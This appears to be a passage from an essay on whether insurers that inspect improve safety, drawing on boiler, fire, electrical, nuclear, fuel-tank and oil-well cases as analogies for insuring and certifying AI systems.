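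An insurer had little power over a stubborn owner once a policy was running. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, a British firm, told the select committee in 1870 that his company could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of owners who had kept using boilers after his company stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous results. A colleague said that many clients would not stop production for an internal examination, so the company had to end the policy or inspect only the outside.

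American insurers later gave themselves a quicker sanction. Smith's *Boiler and Machinery Insurance*, an actuarial paper from the early 1940s, quotes the standard American policy. The policy let any representative of the insurer who found a dangerous condition suspend cover immediately by written notice. The notice suspended only the insurance, although Smith says it allowed the insurer to stop the machine. The owner could keep running the machine without cover unless a state inspector or a lender objected.

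HSB published its findings in its journal, *The Locomotive*, which printed monthly tables of defects and a numbered list of explosions. One monthly table in the 1890 volume counts 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous. Entry 144 in the journal's *Boiler Explosions* list describes a threshing engine that blew up at Grand Forks, in what was then Dakota, and killed its owner. The previous section explained why an insurer may want to keep its findings private. HSB shows that an insurer can still publish them, but its tables did not identify clients, and a long list of other people's explosions was good advertising for a boiler insurer.

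The defect tables are a poor measure of safety. HSB's inspectors classed 12 per cent of defects as dangerous in February 1869, 38 per cent in January 1871, and 8 per cent in one month from the 1890 volume. Boilers did not change that much, so the differences probably come from changes in what inspectors considered dangerous or in the mix of boilers they saw.

### Where the premium went

Boiler insurers spent far more on inspection than on claims. Fitch puts inspection at about half of all premium income in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916). Smith gives exact figures for the American stock companies (insurers with shareholders) operating in New York from 1937 to 1941.

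| Share of premium, 1937–41 | Boilers | Other machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 41.3% | 18.1% |
| Claims | 12.3% | 27.2% |
| Sales and commission | 30.3% | 28.6% |
| Profit or loss | −1.3% | 7.0% |

These insurers spent $3.36 on inspecting boilers for every dollar of claims. They spent more on inspecting boilers and machinery than on inspections for workers' compensation, which brought in more than twelve times as much in premiums.

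Exposure to claims can hardly explain so much spending on its own, so the figures don't prove that exposure produces careful inspection. Inspection and claims together took 53.6 per cent of the premium. For inspection to pay for itself through lower claims, claims without it would have had to reach at least that level, so inspectors would have had to prevent at least 77 per cent of the losses that would otherwise have occurred. That is possible, and Fitch warns that any real saving on inspection risks a disproportionate rise in claims. A simpler explanation is that customers were buying the inspection. Fitch says that a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being paid for one, and the premium was largely a fee for inspection.

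Fitch's pricing formula shows how a firm could charge for the service. The yearly premium in dollars was 25N + L + 2M + 0.1NM, where N was the number of boilers and M was the cover in thousands of dollars. The $25 per boiler paid for inspection and overheads, L allowed for travel costs in the district, and the last two terms paid for claims. Excluding L, the premium for a plant with two boilers and $20,000 of cover was $94. Cutting the cover to $5,000 reduced the premium only to $61, because the inspection charge stayed the same. A client with a small policy therefore still paid for a proper inspection. The £100 policies in Britain evidently did not ensure this.

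Boiler insurers gave careful owners almost no reward through lower premiums. Smith says that insurers set every client's premium from the same manual and did not adjust it for the client's own accident record. They therefore did not offer the choice of precautions at different prices that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. They worked more like regulators, since they set the same terms for everyone and withdrew cover from dangerous boilers.

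### Did inspected boilers explode less often?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the yearly explosion rates of inspected boilers and similar uninspected ones. The surviving figures each lack some of the data needed to make one. HSB's count for 1880, reported in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, lists 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States but not the number of boilers in use.

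| Boilers | Failures | Denominator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSB clients, February 1869 (Scientific American) | One case of slight damage | About 2,500 boilers for one month | Any uninsured boilers |
| All British boilers, 1870 (Bartrip) | 66 explosions | 100,000 to 200,000 boilers | Which of them had inspectors |
| All American boilers, 1880 (Scientific American) | 170 explosions | Not given | The number of boilers, insured or not |
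| Insured American fire-tube boilers above 15 pounds' pressure, 1936–40 (Smith) | 2.8 claims per 1,000 boilers a year | 467,729 boiler-years | Any uninsured boilers |

The rows are not comparable. The rate for insured boilers in the last row is at least four times the British rate for 1870, but it is based on insurance claims, many for minor damage, while the British rate is based on explosions.

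Insurers preferred simpler evidence. HSB reported nine serious boiler explosions in January 1871 and said that none involved a boiler under its care, according to Scientific American's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, which a website republished in 2023. How much this shows depends on what share of the country's boilers HSB looked after. If it had 5 per cent of them, and they were as dangerous as the rest, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that none of the nine explosions involved an HSB boiler.

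Boiler explosions in Britain fell from an average of 63 a year in 1870 to 1874 to 38 a year in 1881 to 1885, while the use of steam power grew. Bartrip lists private inspection as one possible cause among several. Makers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel from 1865, and drilled holes and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Owners who scrapped old iron boilers probably replaced them with stronger ones. Managers and workers may also have become more careful, and an 1880 law made it easier for injured workers to claim against employers.

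Private inspection is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in explosions. One insurer's chief engineer estimated that fewer than 20,000 British boilers had independent inspectors in 1870, less than a fifth of the total. Even if inspection prevented every explosion, inspectors would have had to take on 40 per cent of the boilers uninspected in 1870 to cut explosions by 40 per cent, and more once new boilers are counted. Bartrip concludes that private inspection never controlled explosions nationally. He blames this on owners' freedom to refuse inspectors, whose safety records he calls good.

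Inspection may not account for all of the good records. A witness told the select committee that the firms that paid for inspection or insurance were the ones that already kept their boilers in order. In that case, insured boilers would have exploded less often even if the inspectors had done nothing.

Hardly anyone insured the boilers of American railway locomotives. Fitch reports that these boilers had an excessively high accident rate, which fits the view that insurers made a difference. But Fitch also reports fewer explosions after a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, took control of their design and inspection. Although the data covered only a year or two, they suggest that compulsory inspection could reduce explosions without any insurer bearing the loss.

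The low American claim rates of the late 1930s partly reflect better-built boilers. Massachusetts wrote construction rules for boilers after an explosion killed 58 people in Brockton in 1905, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first national boiler code in 1915. Insurers may deserve some credit for the better construction, since by HSB's account its "Hartford Standards" had quickly become the usual specifications for design and maintenance.

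### Insurers as official inspectors

Many American states now require regular inspections and accept an insurer's inspection in place of their own. Minnesota's statute *Report of Insurer; Exemption from Inspection* requires insurers to inspect every boiler they cover and file a report with the state within 21 days. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations require the insurer's inspector to hold a state certificate, visit at least once a year and give the owner a written list of violations. Tennessee charges owners for a state inspection but not for an insurer's, according to the Tennessee Department of Labor's *Can Deputy state Inspectors or Special insurance Inspectors perform the same certificate inspection*. In Britain, for historical reasons, insurers also carried out the boiler examinations that factory law required, according to Warwick's *An inspection authority's experience of difficulties*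 (1978).

Compulsory inspection removes the weakness that Bartrip identified. An owner who leaves a strict insurer has to accept another insurer's inspector or the state's, so the insurer risks less business by insisting on a repair. The duty to report also prevents an insurer from keeping a client's violation private. But owners can still look for a lenient insurer, so the system depends on the state to check the quality of inspections.

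States do not always manage to check insurers' inspections. The Virginia Office of the State Inspector General's *DOLI VOSH and Boiler Safety Program Audit Report* (2024) found that 40 to 50 per cent of posts in the state's boiler programme were vacant and that officials were still developing a way to check insurers' inspections. The state had imposed no penalty for any of the 30 violations the auditors sampled. In North Carolina the state is also a customer of HSB, which inspects boilers under the state's own insurance programme, according to the North Carolina Office of State Fire Marshal's *Boiler and Machinery*.

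Insurers' inspectors and state inspectors do the same job under the same rules, so it should be possible to compare them. The closest thing to a comparison comes from Texas, where third-party inspectors handle insured boilers and state employees handle uninsured ones. *Selected Inspection Activities at the Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2013), a report by the Texas State Auditor's Office, examined about two and a half years of their work.

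| Texas, September 2010 to February 2013 | Third-party inspectors (insured boilers) | State inspectors (uninsured boilers) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat inspections done late | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Inspections that found violations | 2,385 | 2,054 |
| Approximate share of all inspections | 5% | 8% |
| Violation cases with no check on repairs by the deadline | 64.4% | 58.9% |

The shares in the third row are approximate because their denominators are the department's unaudited totals of 44,908 and 24,464 inspections, which include some boilers that the auditors left out of their counts.

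The lower rate of violations at insured boilers may mean that their owners keep better boilers or that their inspectors overlook more. Re-inspecting a random sample from each group would show which explanation is right, but the department told the auditors that it did not routinely re-inspect. The other rows are easier to interpret because punctuality and follow-up depend less on the state of the boiler. Inspectors of insured boilers were late almost as often as state employees, who had nothing at stake, and were less likely to check repairs by the deadline. The auditors did not separate insurers' own staff from contractors, so the figures cannot be used to test the effect of integration.

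Insurers' own figures are more favourable. FM, an insurer that grew out of New England's factory fire mutuals, reports in *Jurisdictional inspections* that its staff inspected more than 74,000 objects in 2024 and finished 97 per cent of the work on time. FM does not define "on time".

The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which collects violation reports from states and other jurisdictions, is the natural source for a national comparison of insurers' inspectors with the states', but it does not appear to have published one. Its results for early 2015, which the website SAFTENG reproduces, include 1,263 violations in 16,019 inspections of high-pressure boilers, or 8 per cent. The Board breaks these results down by type of equipment, not by the inspector's employer. The raw data exist in at least one state. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *Violation Detail* (2021)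 lists the inspector and the inspector's employer beside each open violation, so a researcher with access could compare the two groups, ideally on boilers of the same age and type.

### What made boilers suitable

A trained person can usually see a boiler wearing out long before it bursts, because scale builds up, plates corrode and seams leak. HSB's inspectors found 1,685,920 defects between 1906 and 1915 and classed about 11 per cent of them as dangerous, which gave owners many chances to make repairs in time. A corroded plate stays corroded until somebody replaces it, so an inspection report is still useful months later. The retailer's refund agent, however, could behave differently the day after its developer updates the model, so an earlier evaluation may no longer apply.

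Engineers also understood why boilers failed. When Fairbairn started, people blamed electricity and other mysterious forces. He held that a boiler burst when the steam pressure exceeded what it could bear, and he tested this by pumping up a locomotive boiler until it gave way. In a later list of 1,046 explosions that Project Gutenberg reproduces, only nine had outside causes such as lightning or fire. Inspectors therefore knew what to look for, and an insurer could require a repair as a condition of cover with some confidence that it would help.

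Insurers saw enough accidents to learn from them, and most were small enough to pay for. Smith's tables imply about 12,000 claims for direct damage to boilers, pressure vessels and pipes in the five years to 1940, averaging roughly $300 each. But Smith warned that many classes of equipment had too few claims to base a price on. Insurers were also slow to offer enough cover for the worst accidents. Fitch says they had long considered about $5,000 a boiler the proper amount, while the Brockton explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property.

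Much of the damage fell on the owner, who lost the boiler, the building and weeks of production, so even an insured owner had reasons to want an honest inspection. Private losses matched public losses less closely when people were hurt. In the policy that Smith describes, the insurer paid first for the owner's property and then for other people's. Cover for injuries was optional, excluded claims under workers' compensation law, and drew on whatever remained of the policy limit. A boiler-maker had told the select committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion." The victims of Victorian explosions were mostly workers, who rarely won damages.

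## Fire, electrical and nuclear insurers that inspect

Most boiler insurers were owned by shareholders, inspected boilers with their own staff and paid claims themselves. Other American industries arranged inspection and insurance differently. New England factory owners set up and owned their own fire insurers. Fire insurers paid a separate laboratory to test electrical goods. In nuclear power, one organisation both inspects and insures the plants, while a second insurer, owned by the operators, also uses grades from an outside review body.

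### Factory owners who insured each other

Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile manufacturer, built a mill to resist fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it charged good and bad mills the same rate. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company, which took only well-protected mills. Similar companies followed, and several of these factory mutuals eventually merged to form FM.

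Courts had only recently begun to accept that insurance could cover carelessness. In 1814, an English court said that nobody could insure against the consequences of their own wrongful acts, except policyholders who also insured one another, because they had as much reason to limit claims as to widen them. Abraham (2005), in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, quotes the jurist James Kent, who in 1828 called it a "vexed question" whether a fire policy covered a fire that began through negligence.

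A factory mutual collected more in premiums than it expected to need and returned the surplus to its members. Suppose 100 mills each pay $1,000. Fires cost $20,000 over the year, and inspection and administration cost $10,000. The company returns the other $70,000, so each mill's insurance costs $300. If sprinklers halve the fire losses, each mill's cost falls to $200. If shareholders owned the company, they would keep that saving until competition forced them to cut premiums.

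The refund gives the members a common interest in preventing fires, but it does little to make any one mill careful. A mill that lets cotton lint pile up and has a $10,000 fire loses only $100 of its refund, and the other 99 mills pay the rest. The mutuals therefore relied on inspection. Their engineers checked construction, pumps, water supply and housekeeping, and an owner who ignored their recommendations could lose cover. Once automatic sprinklers became practical in the late nineteenth century, the mutuals made them a normal condition of insurance.

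As with insured boilers, the mutuals' mills might have had low losses only because their owners were already careful. Suppose that, without insurers, one careful mill in 200 burns each year and one ordinary mill in 50. A mutual that accepts only careful mills will have a quarter of the ordinary fire rate even if its inspections prevent no fires. Its rivals' fire rates will also rise as they lose their best clients. A fair comparison would follow the same mills before and after they installed sprinklers, alongside similar mills that did not.

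Insurers with shareholders set up the Factory Insurance Association to inspect and insure well-protected factories in competition with the mutuals. Mutual ownership is evidently not essential to inspection, though it may make inspection more attractive to an insurer. According to the actuarial paper *Nuclear Energy*, the association later largely administered an early pool for insuring nuclear property.

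FM now also certifies products such as sprinklers and roofing, and the manufacturers pay for the tests. If it approves a sprinkler that does not work, it will bear some of the resulting fire losses, because it insures some of the factories that use it. FM closely resembles a firm that certifies and insures AI systems, except that its exposure comes mainly from the factories that use the sprinkler, while the certification fee comes from the manufacturer. FM can therefore lose a manufacturer's business without losing the factories' insurance premiums.

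### The laboratory that fire insurers paid for

Electric lighting and wiring created a new fire hazard that insurers did not understand well. In 1894, fire insurers backed the opening of the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The laboratory tested equipment but sold no insurance. If it approved a dangerous switch, the insurers paid for the resulting fires and could complain to the laboratory or stop funding it.

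Joint funding also meant that no single insurer had to pay the whole cost of tests that its competitors could copy. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists insurers' funding of electrical standards as one of the cases in which insurers helped society adopt a new technology safely.

Manufacturers later took over paying for the tests, which moved UL to the client-pays model. Insurers still covered fire losses, but they no longer controlled the laboratory's income. A manufacturer whose product failed could look for a more lenient laboratory if its customers would accept another laboratory's mark.

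Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to the insurers. In Weil's view, the arrangement still works because the people who buy electrical products are usually the people they could hurt. These buyers want safe products, so manufacturers want a rigorous test. Weil expects this to fail for frontier AI because many potential victims are neither developers nor users.

The explanation that buyers' self-interest kept UL honest fits toasters better than products whose buyers don't bear most of the risk. A builder chooses the cable for a home where a family will live, a landlord buys a tenant's heater, and a fire in one flat can spread to the next. If the explanation is right, UL's tests should be weaker for cable than for toasters, but Weil doesn't compare them. Buyers also see the same mark whether a test was rigorous or lenient, so they can punish leniency only if somebody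 traces a fire to the product and publicises it.

Building codes and lawsuits could also have kept the tests strict. Codes often require certified equipment, and officials can refuse a certification mark they do not trust. Victims can sue the manufacturer and, as Logue noted, have successfully sued UL itself. Both pressures could in principle apply to AI auditors, because neither depends on the buyer being the person at risk. But a legal requirement can weaken the tests if the law accepts several laboratories' marks, because manufacturers then have a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory.

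An insurer-funded laboratory could settle whether UL's standards depend on buyers by retesting certified products bought from shops. If they do, it should find more failures among products that mainly endanger people other than the buyer.

Car insurers still fund a separate tester, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Weil cites the institute, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians do not choose the car, but insurers pay when it hits someone, because nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against injuring others. The example supports Weil's argument for exposure, and carmakers do not pay for the institute's ratings.

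### Nuclear insurers and their engineers

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has insured reactor operators against claims from the public since 1958. It inspects plants, sets premiums and handles claims for a group of insurance companies, which pay the losses. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes ANI's finances in detail, although ANI supplied much of that material.

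The 23 member companies of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) kept 66 per cent of the risk on each policy in 2019, up from 31 per cent in 1998. The policy limit rose from $200 million to $450 million over the same period, so a single accident could have cost them $297 million in 2019, compared with about $62 million in 1998. If greater exposure makes insurers inspect more strictly, ANI's inspections should have become more demanding over that period, and its records could show whether they did.

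Nuclear policies are large by ordinary standards. The first pool offered $60 million of cover when no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. Larger reactors now have to carry $500 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. But the original $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, so cover has not grown after inflation.

The staff of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) include engineers, former plant operators and radiation protection specialists. They look at workers' exposure, radioactive releases, emergency plans and fire protection, according to ANI's *Engineering*. The group also assesses new reactor designs, which an ANI director discussed on a podcast from the broker WTW, *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026). ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes inspections as a way to reduce the members' risk and gather information for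 underwriting and pricing.

ANI can press for repairs without much fear of losing the client. The law requires operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, and ANI is the only pool that writes it, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

The premium itself is a weak incentive. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the reactor's size and location usually affect it most, and an operator cannot change either by being more careful. A good or bad operating record brings a credit or a surcharge, but a surcharge would hardly matter to an operator tempted to postpone a safety shutdown, because even the whole premium is small compared with what a reactor earns. The average premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000 in 2019. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about that much above its running costs in a day at the wholesale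 prices that *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) gives for its period. It would earn that much in 20 minutes at the peak price in Texas in the summer of 2011, which was $3,000 per megawatt-hour.

Trout has a more favourable view of ANI's pricing. ANI's inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge and tends to match the NRC's reports and a safety index from the industry's review body. However, some agreement is inevitable because ANI already counts regulatory performance when it sets premiums, and its engineers keep in touch with both organisations. The evidence would be stronger if poor ratings from ANI predicted faults that the other two had not yet found.

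Trout also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated one in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review found the insurers' figure closer to the actual record. Insurers were sensible not to rely on the government's estimate. But premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so they would have implied an accident rate higher than the government's even if underwriters had believed its estimate. Even accurate pricing would not show that insurers had made any plant safer.

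ANI is not a mutual, but it returns money to its clients much as the factory mutuals did. It puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and, ten years later, refunds part of that money based on the whole industry's claims.

| Year of premium | Total premiums | Paid into the reserve | Refunded ten years later | Share of the reserve payment refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $20.3 million | $15.1 million | $9.1 million | 60.2% |
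| 1989 | $71.1 million | $53.4 million | $11.5 million | 21.5% |
| 1999 | $36.2 million | $26.7 million | $22.0 million | 82.3% |
| 2008 | $76.0 million | $57.6 million | $53.2 million | 92.4% |

The rise in refunds since 1989 may mostly reflect changes in litigation rather than safety improvements. Lawsuits over radiation multiplied after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Most claims under these policies have come from workers exposed in single incidents, or from neighbours who blamed routine releases within legal limits. Three Mile Island is the only significant American nuclear accident to have produced a claim.

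### A confidential grade and a premium

Plant operators also insure one another. They formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980 to cover property damage above other policies' limits and the cost of accidental shutdowns, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*. NEIL now insures essentially all American nuclear utility property, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). In 2019 it reinsured 27 per cent of ANI's liability policies, so operators shared the cost of harm to one another's neighbours.

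A member of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can owe far more than its premium if other members have accidents. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) charged the South Texas Project $4.785 million for a year and allowed the insurer to demand up to $47.85 million more. The rating agency AM Best notes that NEIL had never used this power and that NEIL employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses.

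NEIL also considers grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island. INPO's teams examine a plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management. They had done more than 1,200 reviews by 2010, an average of over 16 per plant. INPO does not sell insurance, so it has no claims to pay.

INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping that publicity would shame bad operators. Taylor and Wolak quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who read dozens of the reports and found the wording strikingly tactful. Utility chief executives were nervous about blunt written criticism, and INPO depended on their support. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis said that this made discussions more open, but he was INPO's chief executive at the time and so not a neutral judge.

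INPO still used what one chief executive called "management by embarrassment." At a closed annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives every company's score, from one to five.

The grade lets confidential information affect a plant's premium without giving the underwriter the details. If an engineer shows an INPO team a badly maintained pump, the insurer learns only that the plant scored a three. But the pump may be why the plant scored a three instead of a two, so showing it to the team can still raise the premium.

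A larger surcharge strengthens the incentive to fix known faults but weakens the incentive to reveal new ones. If a poor grade added 10 per cent to the South Texas premium, the surcharge would be about $480,000, too little to justify major repairs or to make managers hide faults from INPO. A surcharge of $20 million would justify many more repairs, but it would also make engineers less willing to volunteer problems. INPO's system eases this conflict because the pressure to improve comes largely from other chief executives.

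Because INPO keeps its findings confidential, a plant's neighbours cannot read them, and researchers cannot easily check whether INPO's grades predict accidents. The NRC publishes its own inspection reports, so the public does not have to rely on INPO.

### Credit for the safety record

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after the accident, and fell most at the plants that had been worst. Some of that would have happened anyway, because an unusually bad run rarely lasts. INPO's broad measure of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

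Trout (2026) writes that critical safety incidents fell by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers." Taylor and Wolak credit INPO, changes at the NRC, shared engineering research, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and electricity prices that rewarded reliability, but do not mention insurers among the causes. Arceneaux and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the NRC credits its own oversight. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between the federal government, private insurers and power companies, which is probably the most realistic description.

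The timing makes it hard to give insurers most of the credit. ANI's pool had insured reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island, so its exposure was not enough to prevent the accident. INPO, NEIL and tougher regulation all came shortly afterwards, so their effects are hard to separate.

The regulator also has far greater resources than the insurers. Taylor and Wolak put the NRC's budget at about $1 billion a year and its staff at about 4,000. In 2017, ANI's insurers had $26.7 million of premiums left after payments into the reserve, plus investment income. That money had to cover administration, taxes, brokers' commissions and profit as well as engineering. The NRC has many duties besides inspecting reactors, but it does far more safety work than the insurers could pay for.

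The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, which INPO cannot. It shut Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management, and an industry panel eventually persuaded the company's board to push out its top managers. Taylor and Wolak credit peer pressure for this, but a review body can persuade a company much more easily when the plant cannot reopen without the regulator's permission.

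Nuclear operators also had a reason to police one another whether or not anyone sold them insurance. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," because one more accident could close all their plants.

### Why famous successes do not give a success rate

These insurers and testers had specialist staff, and each dealt with fairly similar facilities or products, whether New England mills, standard electrical products or 58 nuclear sites. Large sums were at stake, especially in nuclear power. Policyholders owned the factory mutuals and NEIL, but not ANI or UL. The arrangements differed most in how closely they joined inspection to insurance.

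| Arrangement | Who inspects or tests | Who pays for it | Who pays for insured losses after a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory mutuals | The insurer's engineers | Policyholders, through premiums | The policyholders jointly |
| Early UL | A separate laboratory | Fire insurers | Fire insurers |
| UL today | A separate laboratory | Manufacturers | Insurers of the damaged property and of the manufacturer |
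| ANI | The pool's engineers | Plant operators, through premiums | Member insurers and reinsurers, including NEIL |
| NEIL and INPO | NEIL's engineers and a separate review body | Plant operators | Plant operators jointly, through NEIL |

Inspection seems to have worked reasonably well both inside insurers and outside them, but these cases don't show that insurers who inspect usually succeed. Historians write about FM and UL because they lasted and became important. They are unlikely to write about an insurer that inspected badly and closed after a few years, and one that never inspected leaves them even less to write about.

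The same problem affects the claim that mutuals do best. Suppose ten insurers are famous for improving safety and nine of them are mutuals. If 90 mutuals and ten companies with shareholders had tried, one in ten of each type would have succeeded, and ownership would have made no difference. Estimating a mutual's chance of success requires counting the failures as well as the famous successes.

A researcher could avoid this by first listing every type of insurance in which inspection was possible, then finding out what happened in each. The list would include insurance for company directors, where insurers often do little to limit corporate misconduct, according to research cited in Trout's earlier article. It would also include British boiler insurance, where some insurers sold £100 policies and sometimes skipped the inspection.

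## Studies that measure the effect of financial exposure on care

Researchers can fairly test the effect of financial exposure only when companies have no choice about a change in who bears losses, and when nothing changes for a similar group. A few such changes have happened in America, mostly because legislators were trying to solve other problems. They involve leaking fuel tanks, abandoned oil wells, car insurance and mortgages.

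### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and older steel ones corrode and leak into groundwater. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners to show they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of private cover or by joining a state fund. Many states created funds because owners of small stations said they could not get affordable insurance. An owner typically paid a fund about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cleanup costs.

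By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 every tank owner needed private insurance. Neighbouring Indiana kept its fund throughout. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

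| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by December 1998. But the drop in Michigan was larger than in Illinois by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate the benefit at about 3,200 avoided leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

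That estimate assumes that, without the change, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, private insurance prevented about 0.95 leaks per 100 facilities a year, or roughly 2,000 in total. That is still more than a quarter of the leaks that would otherwise have happened.

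The insurers' main tool was price. In 2004, one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums, more than the roughly $2,700 it cost to bring the expense forward. Under a state fund, replacing them early saved nothing in fees. Some insurers also refused the worst risks. In 1997, one of the three insurers whose prices the study lists would not cover an unprotected steel system from 1975.

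About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations cut their number of tanks by 16 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in Illinois. Their number of tanks over 20 years old stayed flat, while in Illinois it rose by 31 per cent. The other half came from Michigan's owners closing their leakiest sites sooner. The share of stations that closed was almost the same in both states, so a higher closure rate does not explain Michigan's advantage.

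Some of the benefit arose because private insurance made some owners do early what federal law would soon have required. Many Illinois stations closed abruptly in 1999, just after the exemption for old tanks expired, whereas most of Michigan's old tanks were already gone or upgraded. Insurance probably did more than speed up these changes, because Michigan's leak rate stayed below Illinois's in most years up to 2003.

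Private insurance also gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, because one insurer raised premiums by 10 to 20 per cent after a leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did. The fine for failing to report was $11,000 a day, the insurer could cancel the policy, and an inspector would test the ground when the owner removed the tank. A bigger weakness is that only one state in the study changed its system, so the effect of anything else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could be mistaken for an effect of insurance. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that a companion study found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, but that study used statewide totals, which cannot show which owners improved.

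Exposure alone cannot explain the result, because the state funds were exposed to losses too. Michigan's fund paid for leaks until it went broke, but nobody who ran it profited from preventing leaks, and it charged careful and careless owners the same. A federal official told the researchers that administrators were reluctant to refuse payment to owners who had broken the rules, because a refusal could leave the site polluted. The study therefore shows the value of moving losses to a business that can set prices and turn clients away.

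The study does not measure the net regulatory effect that Trout defines, because owners in all three states were insured and it compares two kinds of insurance. Without any insurance, many stations could not have paid for a serious leak. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines after a leak fail because small firms that cannot pay can escape them through bankruptcy.

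Insurers' own inspections are also only a small part of the explanation. State inspectors visited 30 to 40 per cent of facilities a year in both Michigan and Illinois. The insurers set prices mostly from a tank's age, material and leak history, and encouraged owners to buy leak detection and maintenance from particular outside firms. An AI developer's carelessness is harder to judge from an application form than a tank's age is, so an insurer of AI systems would probably have to rely more on inspection.

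### Oil wells in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to seal it with cement to protect groundwater, which costs thousands of dollars. If the operator goes out of business before sealing the well, the state may have to pay. Regulators call these wells orphan wells. In 2001 and 2002, Texas collected only $1.7 million of the $5.2 million in penalties it imposed for oil and gas violations. The most common reason for nonpayment was that the company had closed and had no assets.

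A 2001 Texas law required every well operator to post a bond, which is a promise to cover clean-up costs that the operator leaves behind. The state had introduced bonds in 1991, but most operators had been able to pay a $100 annual fee instead. An operator with up to ten wells could now post a single $25,000 bond. Nearly all bought theirs from an insurer, usually for 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year, although operators with weak finances or poor safety records could pay more than 10 to 15 per cent. A $25,000 bond cost $500 a year at 2 per cent and $3,750 at 15 per cent. An insurer that paid the state could demand the money back from the operator, so it lost money mainly when the operator was insolvent.

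Operators had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, which was unrelated to its safety. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used these different start dates to compare operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one.

The requirement drove out 5 to 7 operators in every 100, on top of the 10 or so that usually left. Boomhower's online appendix shows that the smallest fifth of operators accounted for much of this increase. Their exit rate rose from 16.5 per cent in 2001 to 28.3 per cent in 2002, while the rate for the largest fifth barely changed. Small operators that stayed cut their output by about 5 per cent.

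The environmental changes were larger. Among operators leaving the industry, orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 per cent, and blowouts per active rig fell by 69 per cent. A blowout occurs when drillers lose control of the pressure in a well.

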